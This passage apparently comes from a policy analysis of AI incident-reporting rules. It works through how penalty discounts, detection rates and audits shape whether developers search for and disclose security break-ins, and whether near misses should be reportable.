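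Its main weakness is that it discourages developers from searching for break-ins. A developer that never looks expects to lose $6 million from each one, because the authority finds one in five and cannot punish the developer for hiding something it did not know about. Finding the break-in raises that loss to $25 million under a duty alone, but only to $7 million with the 90 percent discount. Mandatory audits could force developers to search, but only if the auditors could notice a half-hearted effort. Kolt and colleagues similarly warned that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

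A combined scheme can also treat near misses differently from serious harm. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of sharing incidents with the federal government suggests requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while keeping reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. Reporting the attack on Hugging Face might then have been voluntary, since it killed no one and the company may not count as critical infrastructure. GovAI's plan to require reports of near misses as well would avoid that gap, but regulators would have to define a near miss clearly enough to enforce the requirement.

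The right amount of credit depends on how often authorities can find incidents without the developer's help. If the chance of detection in the example rose from 20 to 50 percent, silence would cost $45 million on average, and developers would report even without a discount. They would still have a reason not to search, because a break-in they had not discovered would cost them $15 million on average and a reported one $25 million. A 50 percent discount would remove that reason, whereas a 95 percent discount is needed when the chance of detection is 20 percent. A legislature could therefore start with generous credit, give it an expiry date, and renew it at a lower rate if victims and auditors had become better at finding incidents.
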